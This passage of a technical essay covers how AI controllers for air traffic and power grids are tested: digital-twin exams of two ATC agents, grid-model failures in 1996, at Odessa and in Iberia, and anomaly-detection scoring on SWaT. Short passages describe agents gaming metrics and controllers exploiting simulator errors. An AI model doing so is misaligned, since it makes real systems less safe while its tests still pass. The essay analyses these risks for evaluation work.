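| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The averages are small, and the team checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits had not created or removed a conflict. These checks were necessary because the limits are half the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. If two aircraft were each off by the full limit in opposite directions, the distance between them could change by the entire minimum. The percentages also leave out background aircraft and any aircraft given instructions that the twin or the agents do not use.

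The team ran a similar check on the 31 practice exercises, and the average errors were again well within the limits. The two checks show that the agents faced nearly the same exercises as human trainees, which makes the instructors' grades easier to interpret. But because both checks compare one simulator with another, they don't test whether the aircraft in either simulator behave like real ones. If the college's model had an error, the twin would reproduce it and neither check would detect it.

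Even so, the Bluebird team has done more checking than is usual. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveyed 22 studies, published up to June 2024, that used digital twins to develop AI. Only six dealt with ensuring fidelity, and nine had no way of updating the simulator as the physical system changed. Few considered whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the real system. The studies often described their simulation methods poorly, and none supplied data or code that would let others repeat the work.

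The sample is small, and most of the studies were about training agents rather than testing them. Half were about communication networks and only one was about energy, so the proportions may differ for power grids or waterworks. Some researchers may have checked fidelity without reporting it. Still, an operator should not assume that a vendor has made even the comparisons that Bluebird published for its digital twin.

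### The exam and its results

NATS's basic course, which follows the requirements of the UK's aviation regulator, lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the Bluebird team decided which parts of the course to apply to machines. It kept four of the six areas in which the college grades trainees: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It left out communication and human factors.

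The team has published exam results for two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising height. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of positions and heights, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to optimise the plans for safety and efficiency.

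Neither agent is a learned model. The team has also developed an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but the published exams do not include it. The published exams therefore show how such an exam works for AI agents in general, but they do not test for problems specific to learned components.

Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises that the team had kept hidden during development. An instructor watched each run, graded every area on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error seldom fails a candidate, but a pattern of errors may, and one apparent safety error can severely lower a grade. A candidate must be judged satisfactory in every area to pass.

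| Agent and date | Areas judged satisfactory | Areas judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk's January report listed three aircraft that missed their agreed exit heights. Hawk's developers revised the rules, and in August every aircraft left at the right height. They also changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, which improved its planning.

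The written reports were useful here because the developers could trace a criticism to particular rules and change them, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Hawk may have improved partly because its developers already knew the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises for the agents, so Hawk probably took the same three again in August. If so, its developers had already read detailed comments on its mistakes in them. Keane and colleagues report that the college has 12 versions of the assessment. A set that Hawk had never attempted would have been a stronger test of the revised rules.

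### Why the agents failed on safety

The assessor failed both agents on safety, even though their aircraft stayed separated throughout. The college teaches controllers to make each instruction fail-safe, so that the aircraft will stay separated even if the controller gives no further instructions and the weather or a pilot's response differs from what was expected.

Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another, on a crossing path, needs to climb from 25,000 to 34,000 feet. An agent may approve the whole climb because it predicts that the second aircraft will be well above the first when their paths cross. But if the climbing aircraft is heavier than expected, it may only have reached 30,000 feet by then. A controller who follows the college's method could instead approve a climb to 29,000 feet and wait until the aircraft have passed before approving the rest. Even if the radio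 then failed, the two would remain 1,000 feet apart.

The assessor noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only losses of separation.

The exam conditions made such a score easier to achieve. The college's performance model has none of the random variation in the learned probabilistic model, so aircraft climb and descend predictably, and relying on an exact prediction rarely causes problems. Real aircraft would sometimes climb more slowly than predicted, and some of the instructions that the assessor criticised might then lead to a loss of separation. The team plans to design exercises that use the probabilistic model, which would test this directly.

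Three exercises totalling 90 minutes are also too few to show that losses of separation are rare. Even if they had represented real traffic perfectly, 90 minutes without a loss would show only, at 95% confidence, that losses occur less than about twice an hour. The instructors' stricter standard produced much more information from the same test, because faults in technique are common enough to appear within 90 minutes. But the exercises cannot show how often such a fault would lead to a loss of separation.

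Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result, which was satisfactory in three of four areas, as close to a passing grade. That is generous, because the fourth area was safety, and the college's entire method of control is based on the fail-safe principle.

### Expert grades and numerical metrics

Grades are only useful if instructors broadly agree on them. To test this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs identically and 0 means no relationship. A second measure of agreement, Kendall's W, was 0.64 out of 1. Shuffling the grades at random gave much lower values. Instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people.

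These figures show real agreement, but with considerable variation between individuals. One instructor's grade could therefore be misleading, which is a good reason to have an assessor review the reports. Agreement also does not prove that the grades predict safety in operation. The instructors work to the same curriculum, so they could all miss errors that a machine would make but a human trainee would not.

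Another drawback is that one instructor would need 1,500 hours to watch the 3,000 half-hour exercises that the twin can run in 30 hours. The twin therefore also calculates metrics as it runs, including losses of separation, missed exit conditions, early departures from the sector and estimated fuel use. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics do not fully capture whether an agent's decisions are appropriate.

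The most promising metric, which the team calls technical safety, predicts each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether the aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. In the example above, it should reject the direct climb to 34,000 feet even if the simulated aircraft passed safely. The metric would apply much of the instructors' reasoning faster than human graders can.

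The metric itself needs validation, starting with its margins for uncertainty. If they are too narrow, the metric will miss dangerous instructions, and if they are too wide, it will reject good ones. Keane and colleagues suggest using instructors' grades to help decide how much weight to give each metric. Instructors would also need to keep reviewing some runs, because an agent trained to score well on a metric may find ways to do so that a controller would not accept.

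There is still no comparison of the agents with experienced controllers. Keane and colleagues propose that agents should have to match such controllers on most metrics, but the published exams used a standard for beginners. The twin may eventually help provide human results too. NATS (2026) reported using a platform based on the same technology to assess prospective trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

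### What the exams could not show

The exams did not test radio communication. Human controllers speak to pilots one at a time on a shared frequency and check that each pilot repeats the instruction correctly. Hawk and Falcon sent text commands in a fixed format, and the twin allowed several transmissions at once. An agent could issue five urgent instructions in the same second in the twin, but on a real frequency the fifth pilot would have to wait for the other four exchanges to finish. The twin can simulate delayed responses and misunderstood instructions, but simulating these does not test whether an agent can manage a crowded frequency.

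Coordination was also simpler than in real operations. The team fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents only had to keep to those agreements. A human controller may have to negotiate a new height or handover point when traffic builds up.

The exams also did not cover human factors. For trainees, these include their attitude to training and how they recover from mistakes, and the team has yet to decide what the equivalent would be for a machine. The instructors observed and graded but did not share control with an agent, as a controller might in practice, so the exams did not test whether a controller would notice a bad instruction in time or trust the agent too much. Bluebird's researchers address trust in a separate paper, *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

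Rare emergencies are a harder problem because the twin is based on limited data about them. Users must currently set up events such as radio failures and sudden losses of cabin pressure by hand, and Keane and colleagues exclude emergency flights from the data they base the twin on. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure usually descends much faster than normal, so its path would probably fall outside the conditions in which the team has compared the model with real measurements. The twin might still produce a plausible-looking descent, but handling it well wouldn't show that an agent could handle a real one.

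The twin also does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect only when a condition is met. It simplifies the busier lower airspace around London's airports. A storm that closed an airport could involve all three at once.

A language model can already generate traffic scenarios for the twin from written requests, and the team hopes to add unexpected events such as storms. With automatic feedback on its errors, OpenAI's GPT-5 met the 100% threshold in tests of whether a scenario had the requested traffic, routes and duration. These tests used a coarse grid with points 20 nautical miles apart. They did not measure whether the traffic was realistic, which would require comparing it with recorded flights.

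Keane and colleagues also question whether assessing the twin and an agent separately is enough, though they assume so for now. They note that the two may behave unexpectedly when connected, and that errors in synthetic scenarios can affect an agent trained on them. If an agent learns from a twin in which aircraft never climb as slowly as some real ones do, an exam in the same twin will not reveal the mistake. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned to give an agent live traffic data in a 2026 experiment, which would at least test it on traffic that the twin did not generate.

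## Where simulation stops being evidence: grid models compared with recorded events

The Bluebird team could not check its air traffic twin against emergencies because it had few records of them. Power engineers can make this kind of check because instruments across a grid record every major disturbance. They can run the same sequence of events through their planning models and see whether the results match the recordings. Sometimes the results have not matched at all. None of the events described here was an AI failure, but an operator testing an AI component in simulation would depend on the same kinds of model.

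### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, for example by halving the time step to see whether the answer changes. Calibration adjusts uncertain values, such as the share of electric motors in a city's demand, until the output matches measurements. Validation compares the model with measurements of the real system to judge whether the model is good enough for a stated use. It should use measurements that were not used for calibration, because a model with enough adjustable values can match almost any single recording. Grid engineers often need the same recordings for both calibration and validation, and Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) present them as an opportunity to do both.

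The stated use matters because a model that estimates energy losses well may be useless for predicting whether generators will stay in step after a short circuit. The range of conditions matters too. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) describes the model inside a digital twin as an abstraction valid under a limited set of conditions. The validated range is the part of those conditions in which someone has compared the model with real measurements.

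Electricity demand is a good example of why a model can fail outside that range. Demand changes with voltage, and a common formula for this is:

P = P₀ × (V/V₀)ⁿ

P₀ is the demand at the normal voltage V₀. The exponent n is 2 for a simple heater and closer to 0 for many motors, which draw more current to make up for a lower voltage.

| Type of demand | Power at 98% of normal voltage | Power at 80% of normal voltage |
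|---|---|---|
| Constant power (n = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Constant current (n = 1) | 98% | 80% |
| Constant impedance (n = 2) | 96% | 64% |

The three versions differ enormously in an emergency, but on an ordinary day the voltage stays near normal and they differ by only a few per cent, which the usual variation in demand can easily hide. Years of data from ordinary days might therefore fail to show which version is right.

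A grid model can be wrong because it leaves out some behaviour of the real system or because its parameters do not match the installed equipment. Either error can stay hidden until conditions move outside the validated range.

### The outage of 10 August 1996

On a hot afternoon in August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. Canada and the Pacific Northwest had been sending large amounts of power south to California. A major line sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. About five minutes later two smaller lines were also out, and thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to shut down because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between north and south roughly once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

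Engineers describe such swings with a damping ratio, ζ. Each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before, so swings die out if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative.

In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) ran the recorded sequence through the region's standard planning model, which contained data from the individual utilities. In the simulation, the swings died out. Engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs put the model's damping ratio at 8.1%, which would make each swing about 60% the size of the last. In the recordings, the ratio was −7.62% shortly before the break-up, so each real swing was about 1.6 times the size of the last. The simulated voltage also held up while the real voltage sagged, and the simulated frequency drop was only 60% of the real one.

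The team made five changes before the model reproduced the event.

| Standard model | Corrected model | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The direct-current link to Los Angeles held its power constant | The link's controls reached their limits and its power joined in the swings | Missing behaviour |
| No automatic generation control | Control signals raised output at three dams | Missing behaviour |
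| Large steam plants responded at once to falling frequency | They did not respond in the time simulated | Wrong parameters |
| Little detail on voltage control along the lower Columbia River | Each plant's actual controls and limits | Missing behaviour |
| Demand in the Northwest and Canada behaved as constant current | A mixture of motors and other loads | Both |

With these changes the simulated damping ratio before the break-up was −6.35%, reasonably close to the recorded value.

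The grid was also in an unusual state. Apart from a smaller break-up five weeks earlier, operators had not seen swings of this kind persist since 1976, the last year with such good hydroelectric conditions, so two decades of records offered few chances to catch the error. Even measurements from the same day could have been misleading. In a published comment on the paper, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave a damping ratio of 8.4% for 10:52 that morning. By 14:52, after another line had failed, it was 3.7%.

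Hauer also pointed out that a working group of western utilities had reported nearly all of these modelling problems some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that the industry had approved such groups' recommendations but had not implemented them.

### Two models that fit the same recording

The Powertech engineers, Morison, Yirga and Kundur, had reproduced the growing swings with a different set of changes to the model, treating more of the demand as constant power and not modelling motors in detail. They thought the direct-current link and the automatic controls had some effect but were not the fundamental cause. They found that retuning stabilisers at three power plants in southern California would have prevented the instability, while Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have done so.

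Both teams could match the recording, so the recording alone could not show which was right. Kosterev and colleagues objected that the Powertech changes ignored what customers were probably running that day, mainly air conditioners and irrigation pumps. They warned that a model fitted to one condition may fit others badly. That is a good reason to prefer physically realistic changes, but the warning also applies to their own model, which they had adjusted until it matched this event. The match showed that they had calibrated the model successfully, but to validate it they would have needed to predict a different disturbance.

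Demand remains hard to model. Kosterev (2013) told colleagues that engineers could tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models could predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

After the outage, utilities improved their models and widened their safety margins. They cut a transfer limit by 150 megawatts (MW) for the summer of 1997 because their simulation software still represented the direct-current link poorly. The western grid's coordinating body also began requiring performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years for use in model validation, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

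### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

Testing a plant when it connects to the grid does not help much if the model cannot represent how the plant will behave. On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, while a turbine was starting up for a test. The short circuit lasted no more than three AC cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then cut their output by 1,112 MW, accounting for most of the 1,340 MW lost in total.

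The fault had not cut off any of these solar plants. Their own controls and protection reduced the power, according to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its regional partner Texas RE. A solar plant feeds the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. A circuit in each inverter, called a phase-locked loop, keeps it synchronized with the grid's voltage. A short circuit can shift that voltage abruptly, and at some plants the loop lost synchronism and the inverters shut down. This loss of synchronism caused the largest part of the solar reduction, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*.

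Planners' usual simulations could not have shown the solar tripping at Odessa. They treat the grid's three phases as one balanced wave and advance in steps of a quarter of a cycle, about four thousandths of a second. The Odessa fault was on a single phase, and some of the protection acted within one cycle. NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of solar tripping from this and earlier events. The usual simulations can accurately represent only one of them, while electromagnetic transient simulations, which follow the electrical waveform in much finer detail, can represent eight.

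The finer method still depends on accurate plant models. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had detailed models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but it had not yet validated them, and they appeared to lack the protection functions that had tripped the inverters. In simulated tests of high voltage and sudden phase shifts, several plants had not shown the behaviour that later appeared in the field. ERCOT's operational studies used the same models as its long-range planning, so they could not serve as an independent check. Both kinds of study had included single-phase faults like this one but had not predicted the loss.

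The investigators found other behaviour that ERCOT had not known about. When one manufacturer's inverters stopped producing power, their capacitors stayed connected and kept raising the local voltage. At one plant, reactive power, which supports voltage, rose from 9 to 16 megavars just as the plant lost the ability to control it.

In the Odessa event, the models were wrong mainly because they left out plant behaviour. NERC and Texas RE distinguish this from wrong parameters. They use "fidelity" for whether a model includes the plant's control and protection functions, and "quality" for whether its settings match the installed equipment. An operator who checks only the settings will not notice that a function is missing from the model.

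The problem was also well known. NERC had already published four reports on similar events in California between 2016 and 2020 and issued two alerts to the industry. Many plant owners had read NERC's guidelines without following them. Auditors checked documents stating that a plant would stay connected during a fault, but not whether it had done so.

A larger disturbance followed in the same area in June 2022. This time some inverters drove their current above its rated limit during the fault and shut down. Engineers wrote new software to prevent this, but NERC noted that the manufacturer's staff had to install it on site and did so only at plants that asked for it. The detailed models also needed changing. Two plants with identical inverters might now respond differently to the same fault, so planners need to know which software each one runs. NERC issued further alerts about inverter-based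 plants in 2023 and 2024, and in May 2025 it issued one at its highest level, demanding action on the plants' performance and models.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

There is less evidence about models for the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final report of the official expert panel, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The blackout was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose.

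That morning, operators had damped several oscillations. Their measures worked but also reduced the load on transmission lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and reconnecting them by hand took time. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Then generators began to trip, and each time one that had been absorbing reactive power tripped, the voltage rose for the rest. Three groups totalling about 2,000 MW disconnected within 20 seconds. Four seconds later Spain lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

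ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) does not include a faulty model in its simplified tree of root causes. Its recommendations on oscillations do cover modelling, along with damping, monitoring and detection. So the blackout, unlike the 1996 comparison, is not a proven failure of simulation.

Some of the findings would still matter to anyone building a simulator of the Iberian grid. Many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A model that assumed the required settings might have kept plants running at voltages where the real ones tripped. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, gives the direct cause as "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage stability, which engineers could miss if they studied the two separately. No earlier European blackout had taken this form, so engineers had no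 recorded event of the same kind to check a model against.

In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the American research institute EPRI points out that the simulations grid operators use to plan for voltage problems, both a day ahead and in real time, depend on accurate models and prompt reassessment. Control-room tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes or when something triggers them, but operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the incident. EPRI noted that public reports had not documented which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the electricity companies involved, paid for the review, so its criticism of grid operation deserves some caution. The gap in the public record is still important, because outsiders cannot tell without that information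 whether a simulation gave false reassurance.

Missing measurements limit validation as much as a poor model does. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the investigating panel had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) tests a cascade mechanism on an artificial grid of 2,000 nodes, which its authors say is not a model of the Iberian system. In one run, the voltage at the most exposed plant ended at 1.0999996 times its nominal value, just below the 1.10 setting for the first stage of the plant's overvoltage protection. An error of less than one part in a million could have put the plant over that threshold. Real grids will rarely stop so close to a limit, but when they do, a single simulated run is poor evidence that a plant would have stayed connected.

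### What an AI controller adds

In all three events, people were running the grid in more or less established ways, and the recordings that engineers use to validate models come from the same kind of operation. An AI controller may run the grid differently, and it is usually worth buying only if it does. Suppose operators have always kept a line between 395 and 415 kilovolts, and a controller learns to hold it at 419 because higher voltage reduces losses. This may be within the permitted limits, but the records contain almost nothing about how nearby plants behave at that voltage. The controller has moved the grid outside the model's validated range without any storm or fault.

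Training makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores best in the simulator, and errors in the controller's favour raise the score. If 100 ways of running a plant all really cost $100,000 a day, and a simulator estimates their costs with random errors that have a standard deviation of $2,000, the cheapest-looking option will appear to cost about $95,000 on average. The apparent saving is just the largest favourable error. Reinforcement learning can try millions of variations, so it has many more chances to find such an error.

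A controller trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors in ways that make the real grid less safe. One trained on the standard 1996 model of the western grid could have learned to send more power to California, because the simulated swings always died out. One trained on the 2021 Texas models could have learned to hold less reserve on sunny days, because the simulated solar plants stayed connected during faults. Each controller would then have passed its tests in the same simulator. An ordinary controller designed with a bad model can also fail, but its designer has not tried millions of alternatives and kept the one that benefited most from the model's errors.

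### How far a small error can spread

A short derivation gives a limit on how much simulator error can matter. Suppose the simulator and the real plant start in the same state and run the same controller for H steps. As long as they still agree, the simulator gets the next state wrong with probability at most ε. The chance that they agree throughout is then at least (1 − ε)^H. If they agree throughout, either both fail or neither does, so the two failure probabilities can differ by no more than the chance of a disagreement:

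|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

A day has 96 quarter-hour steps. If the simulator is wrong in at most 0.1% of steps, Hε is 9.6 percentage points (the exact middle term is 9.2). A controller that never failed in simulation might therefore fail on almost one real day in ten. Running more simulations would not reduce this error, which is separate from the sampling error in estimates of rare failures.

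To bring the limit down to one day in 1,000, ε would have to be about 1 in 96,000. Since n clean tests support a limit of about 3/n, an operator would need about 288,000 independent steps in which the simulator matched reality, or 3,000 days of recordings. Operating the real system for 3,000 days without a failure would support the same claim directly. The simulator's only advantage is that old recordings may already exist and can be used for more than one controller, but they have to cover the states that the new controller would visit.

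This is a worst case because it assumes that every disagreement turns a safe day into a failure, when most would be harmless. If a simulator puts the water level in a tank one centimetre too high, the controller will probably correct the difference at the next step. For quantities such as voltage, no prediction is exactly right, so testers have to choose a tolerance for what counts as wrong. Errors within that tolerance usually fade in a stable system, but in the last minute before the 1996 break-up they would have grown with every swing.

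In another respect the bound is generous, because it assumes the error rate stays below ε in every state the controller reaches, while engineers can usually measure only an average. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so a simulator with an average error rate of 0.1% is wrong for about 35 of them, or nearly nine hours. Those errors could all fall within a single storm, and engineers couldn't tell from the average that the simulator's results for the storm were worthless.

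### Uncertainty estimates, varied parameters and revalidation

A common way to estimate a simulator's uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning that the controller has reached states the data covers poorly. The operator can then penalise such states in training, or switch to conventional control when they occur. This works best where the models have different gaps, but 16 of the 18 solar plants affected at Odessa had standard library models in the usual simulations. If all the models lack the same protection function, they will produce similar wrong predictions and the method won't flag the error.

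Varying the simulator's parameters guards against a controller that works only at one exact setting. Testers might run the controller with different mixtures of motors and heaters, slower valves or delayed measurements, and accept it only if it copes with all of them. In the Powertech study, changing the loads and adding automatic generation control moved the damping ratio from 8.1% to −3.2%, so testing a wide range of loads before 1996 might have revealed the danger. This approach would have helped much less at Odessa, because changing parameters cannot add a function the model lacks. The ranges also need to be based on evidence, because ranges that are too narrow miss the real plant and ranges that are too wide may make the controller too cautious to be useful.

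Neither method replaces new measurements. After each significant event, engineers can replay it in the simulator, look for the cause of any mismatch and repeat the controller's tests on the corrected simulator. NERC and Texas RE recommended adding such a feedback loop to the reliability standards. An operator would also want to do this after an AI controller has been in service for a while, because its decisions will have produced data from states missing from the earlier records.

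Operators can sometimes measure how the grid behaves without waiting for an accident. After 1996 the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission network, began a project that let an operator make a small, deliberate change in the power on the direct-current link and measure how the grid's swings died away. Such a test fits into a short window and measures the damping under that day's conditions. It cannot show how equipment behaves in a severe fault, because a signal strong enough to trigger the protection would cause the disturbance that the test is meant to prevent. Engineers have to take the equipment off the grid to test that behaviour safely. The new inverter software from 2022 went through such a test on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed.

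## Experiments on physical testbeds and hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test like the one for the new inverter software, only the process is simulated. A physical testbed has a real process too, usually at a small scale.

Real equipment has features that simulations often idealise or leave out, such as sensor noise. Noise is about 0.1% in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to test fault detectors. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a small distillation plant, where noise is 0.5% to 2%. Singh and colleagues warn that a simulator whose clock never varies can hide unsafe behaviour. Real messages also go missing, and real devices behave in ways that nobody modelled, as the Odessa inverters did.

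### A hardware-in-the-loop test, step by step

When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to open. A laboratory can test a real relay against a simulated grid.

1. Engineers build a model of the surrounding grid and choose a time step, for example 50 microseconds. The simulator has to finish calculating each step before that much real time has passed, because the relay will not wait. One cycle of a 60 Hz grid then contains about 333 steps.
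2. They connect the relay. Amplifiers turn the simulated currents and voltages into real ones at the levels the relay would receive in a substation, and a wire carries its trip signal back to the simulator.
3. They load the software and settings that the site uses, then send known signals to check the wiring. If the simulator puts out 5 amps, the relay should read 5 amps.
4. They simulate normal operation for a while, during which the relay should do nothing.
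5. They short-circuit a simulated line. The current surges, the relay sends its trip signal and the simulator opens the simulated breaker. The current reaching the relay then falls, which closes the loop.
6. They repeat the fault at other places on the line and at other moments in the cycle, then add noisy measurements and late or missing messages.
7. They compare the response times with the requirement and discard any run in which the simulator fell behind real time.

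An AI component should run in this loop on the same computer it will use at the site. Suppose a learned model has to confirm each fault before the breaker opens, and the whole sequence may take no more than 100 milliseconds. The breaker needs 50 and the relay 20, which leaves 30 for the model. The model usually answers in 12 milliseconds, but once in 200 faults the computer is busy and the model takes 45. The sequence then takes 115 milliseconds, even though the model's average time is well under 30. A simulation that treats the model's answer as instant would miss this delay, and ten hardware tests would have a 95% chance of missing it.

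Tests on physical hardware cannot run faster than real time. But at 30 seconds a run, the 2,995 failure-free runs that support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 take only about 25 hours.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests give the strongest evidence about the device and its timing. The grid is still a model, so a relay tested against the 2021 Texas models would have faced solar plants that never tripped, unlike the real ones. Missing records can also limit what a test supports. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a robot's force measurements are complete but cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is missing.

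### The SWaT water-treatment testbed

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a testbed at the iTrust research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes it as a scaled-down but fully operational purification plant. Its six stages include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis, and its data come from 51 sensors and actuators.

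Most studies use a recording from December 2015, which researchers describe as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 staged attacks. *SRLR* (2025), which proposes a way to detect attacks on industrial controllers, reports 495,000 readings for training and 449,919 for testing. Attacks account for about 12.14% of the test readings.

A typical detector trains only on data from the normal days, learning either to predict the next set of readings or to compress and reconstruct the current set. During the test period, it uses the size of its error as an anomaly score and flags any reading whose score passes a threshold. The 2017 study already used this approach, with a neural network that took about two weeks to train, compared with 30 minutes for an older statistical method.

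Researchers usually grade the flags with an F1 score. Precision, P, is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, and recall, R, is the share of attack readings that the detector flagged. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On SWaT, this score depends mostly on one attack. It lasted 598 minutes, while each of the others took less than 30, according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). At one reading per second, that attack makes up about two-thirds of all attack readings. A detector that flagged all of it, missed the other 35 attacks and raised no false alarms would score 0.79.

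That is about as good as the published deep-learning detectors. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) evaluated six of them on SWaT and obtained scores between 0.77 and 0.81. The scores alone don't show whether the six missed the shorter attacks.

### Scores that credit a whole attack for one detected reading

For years, many papers reported much higher figures because they used point adjustment, a rule that counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The rule still counts false alarms one reading at a time.

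Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, one per second, and includes one attack lasting 1,000 seconds. A program that flags 1% of readings at random will flag about 10 during the attack and 90 outside it. Its chance of missing the attack completely is about 1 in 23,000.

| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading counts separately | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 0.02 |
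| Point adjustment | 1,000/1,090 = 0.92 | 1,000/1,000 = 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Each attack and each false alarm counts once | 1/91 = 0.01 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.02 |

The last row is a simple version of the event-based scores that *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) contrasts with the other two.

More generally, let a program flag a share q of readings at random, let each attack last L readings, and let attacks cover a share a of the recording. Its expected results under point adjustment are roughly:

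R = 1 − (1 − q)^L

P = aR / (aR + (1 − a)q)

Point-adjusted scoring counts every reading in an attack as detected if any one of them is flagged. When attacks are long, flagging a tiny share of readings at random therefore brings recall close to 1, and precision stays high because there are few false alarms. SWaT has one ten-hour attack and 35 of about nine minutes each, so flagging 0.5% of its readings at random gives an F1 score of about 0.97.

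Experimental results match this arithmetic. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), random scores reached 0.969 on SWaT with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. A detector that flagged every reading would also get 0.216. An untrained neural network with random weights scored 0.869 with adjustment and 0.789 without, so neither score separated it from trained detectors.

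Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range-based score, which measures how well flagged periods overlap with attacks and penalises detectors that report one attack as many separate fragments.

| Method on SWaT | Point-adjusted F1 | Ordinary F1 | Range-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
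| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD (deep learning) | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |

Of the six deep-learning detectors, Anomaly Transformer scored best with point adjustment but worst on the ordinary and range-based scores. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises many correlated sensors with a few combined variables, beat all six on those two scores. These scores are still optimistic because Sarfraz and colleagues, to match earlier papers, chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data, which an operator cannot do before an attack.

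*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends point adjustment, arguing that plant staff care whether a detector caught an anomaly and care little how many readings it flagged. I agree about staff priorities, but counting events meets that need without the distortion. In the worked example, staff would have had about 90 false alarms in under three hours, and the program would still have scored 0.96 with point adjustment.

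Newer metrics are harder to fool, provided that researchers report all their attempts. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) scored random detectors with these metrics on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT. With a single run, a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series under any metric. When the tester could report the best of three runs, a random detector reached that threshold on a quarter of the series under affiliation-F1. Metrics based on precision and recall were much harder to fool. An operator should therefore ask a vendor how many runs it made as well as which metric it used.

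Recent papers also use different test sets. *PhaseNet++* (2026) avoids point adjustment, but 21% of the windows in its SWaT test set are attacks (546, against 2,080 normal ones). A detector that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 0.34 on that set and 0.22 on the full test period, so results from the two are not comparable.

### Changes between the training and test periods

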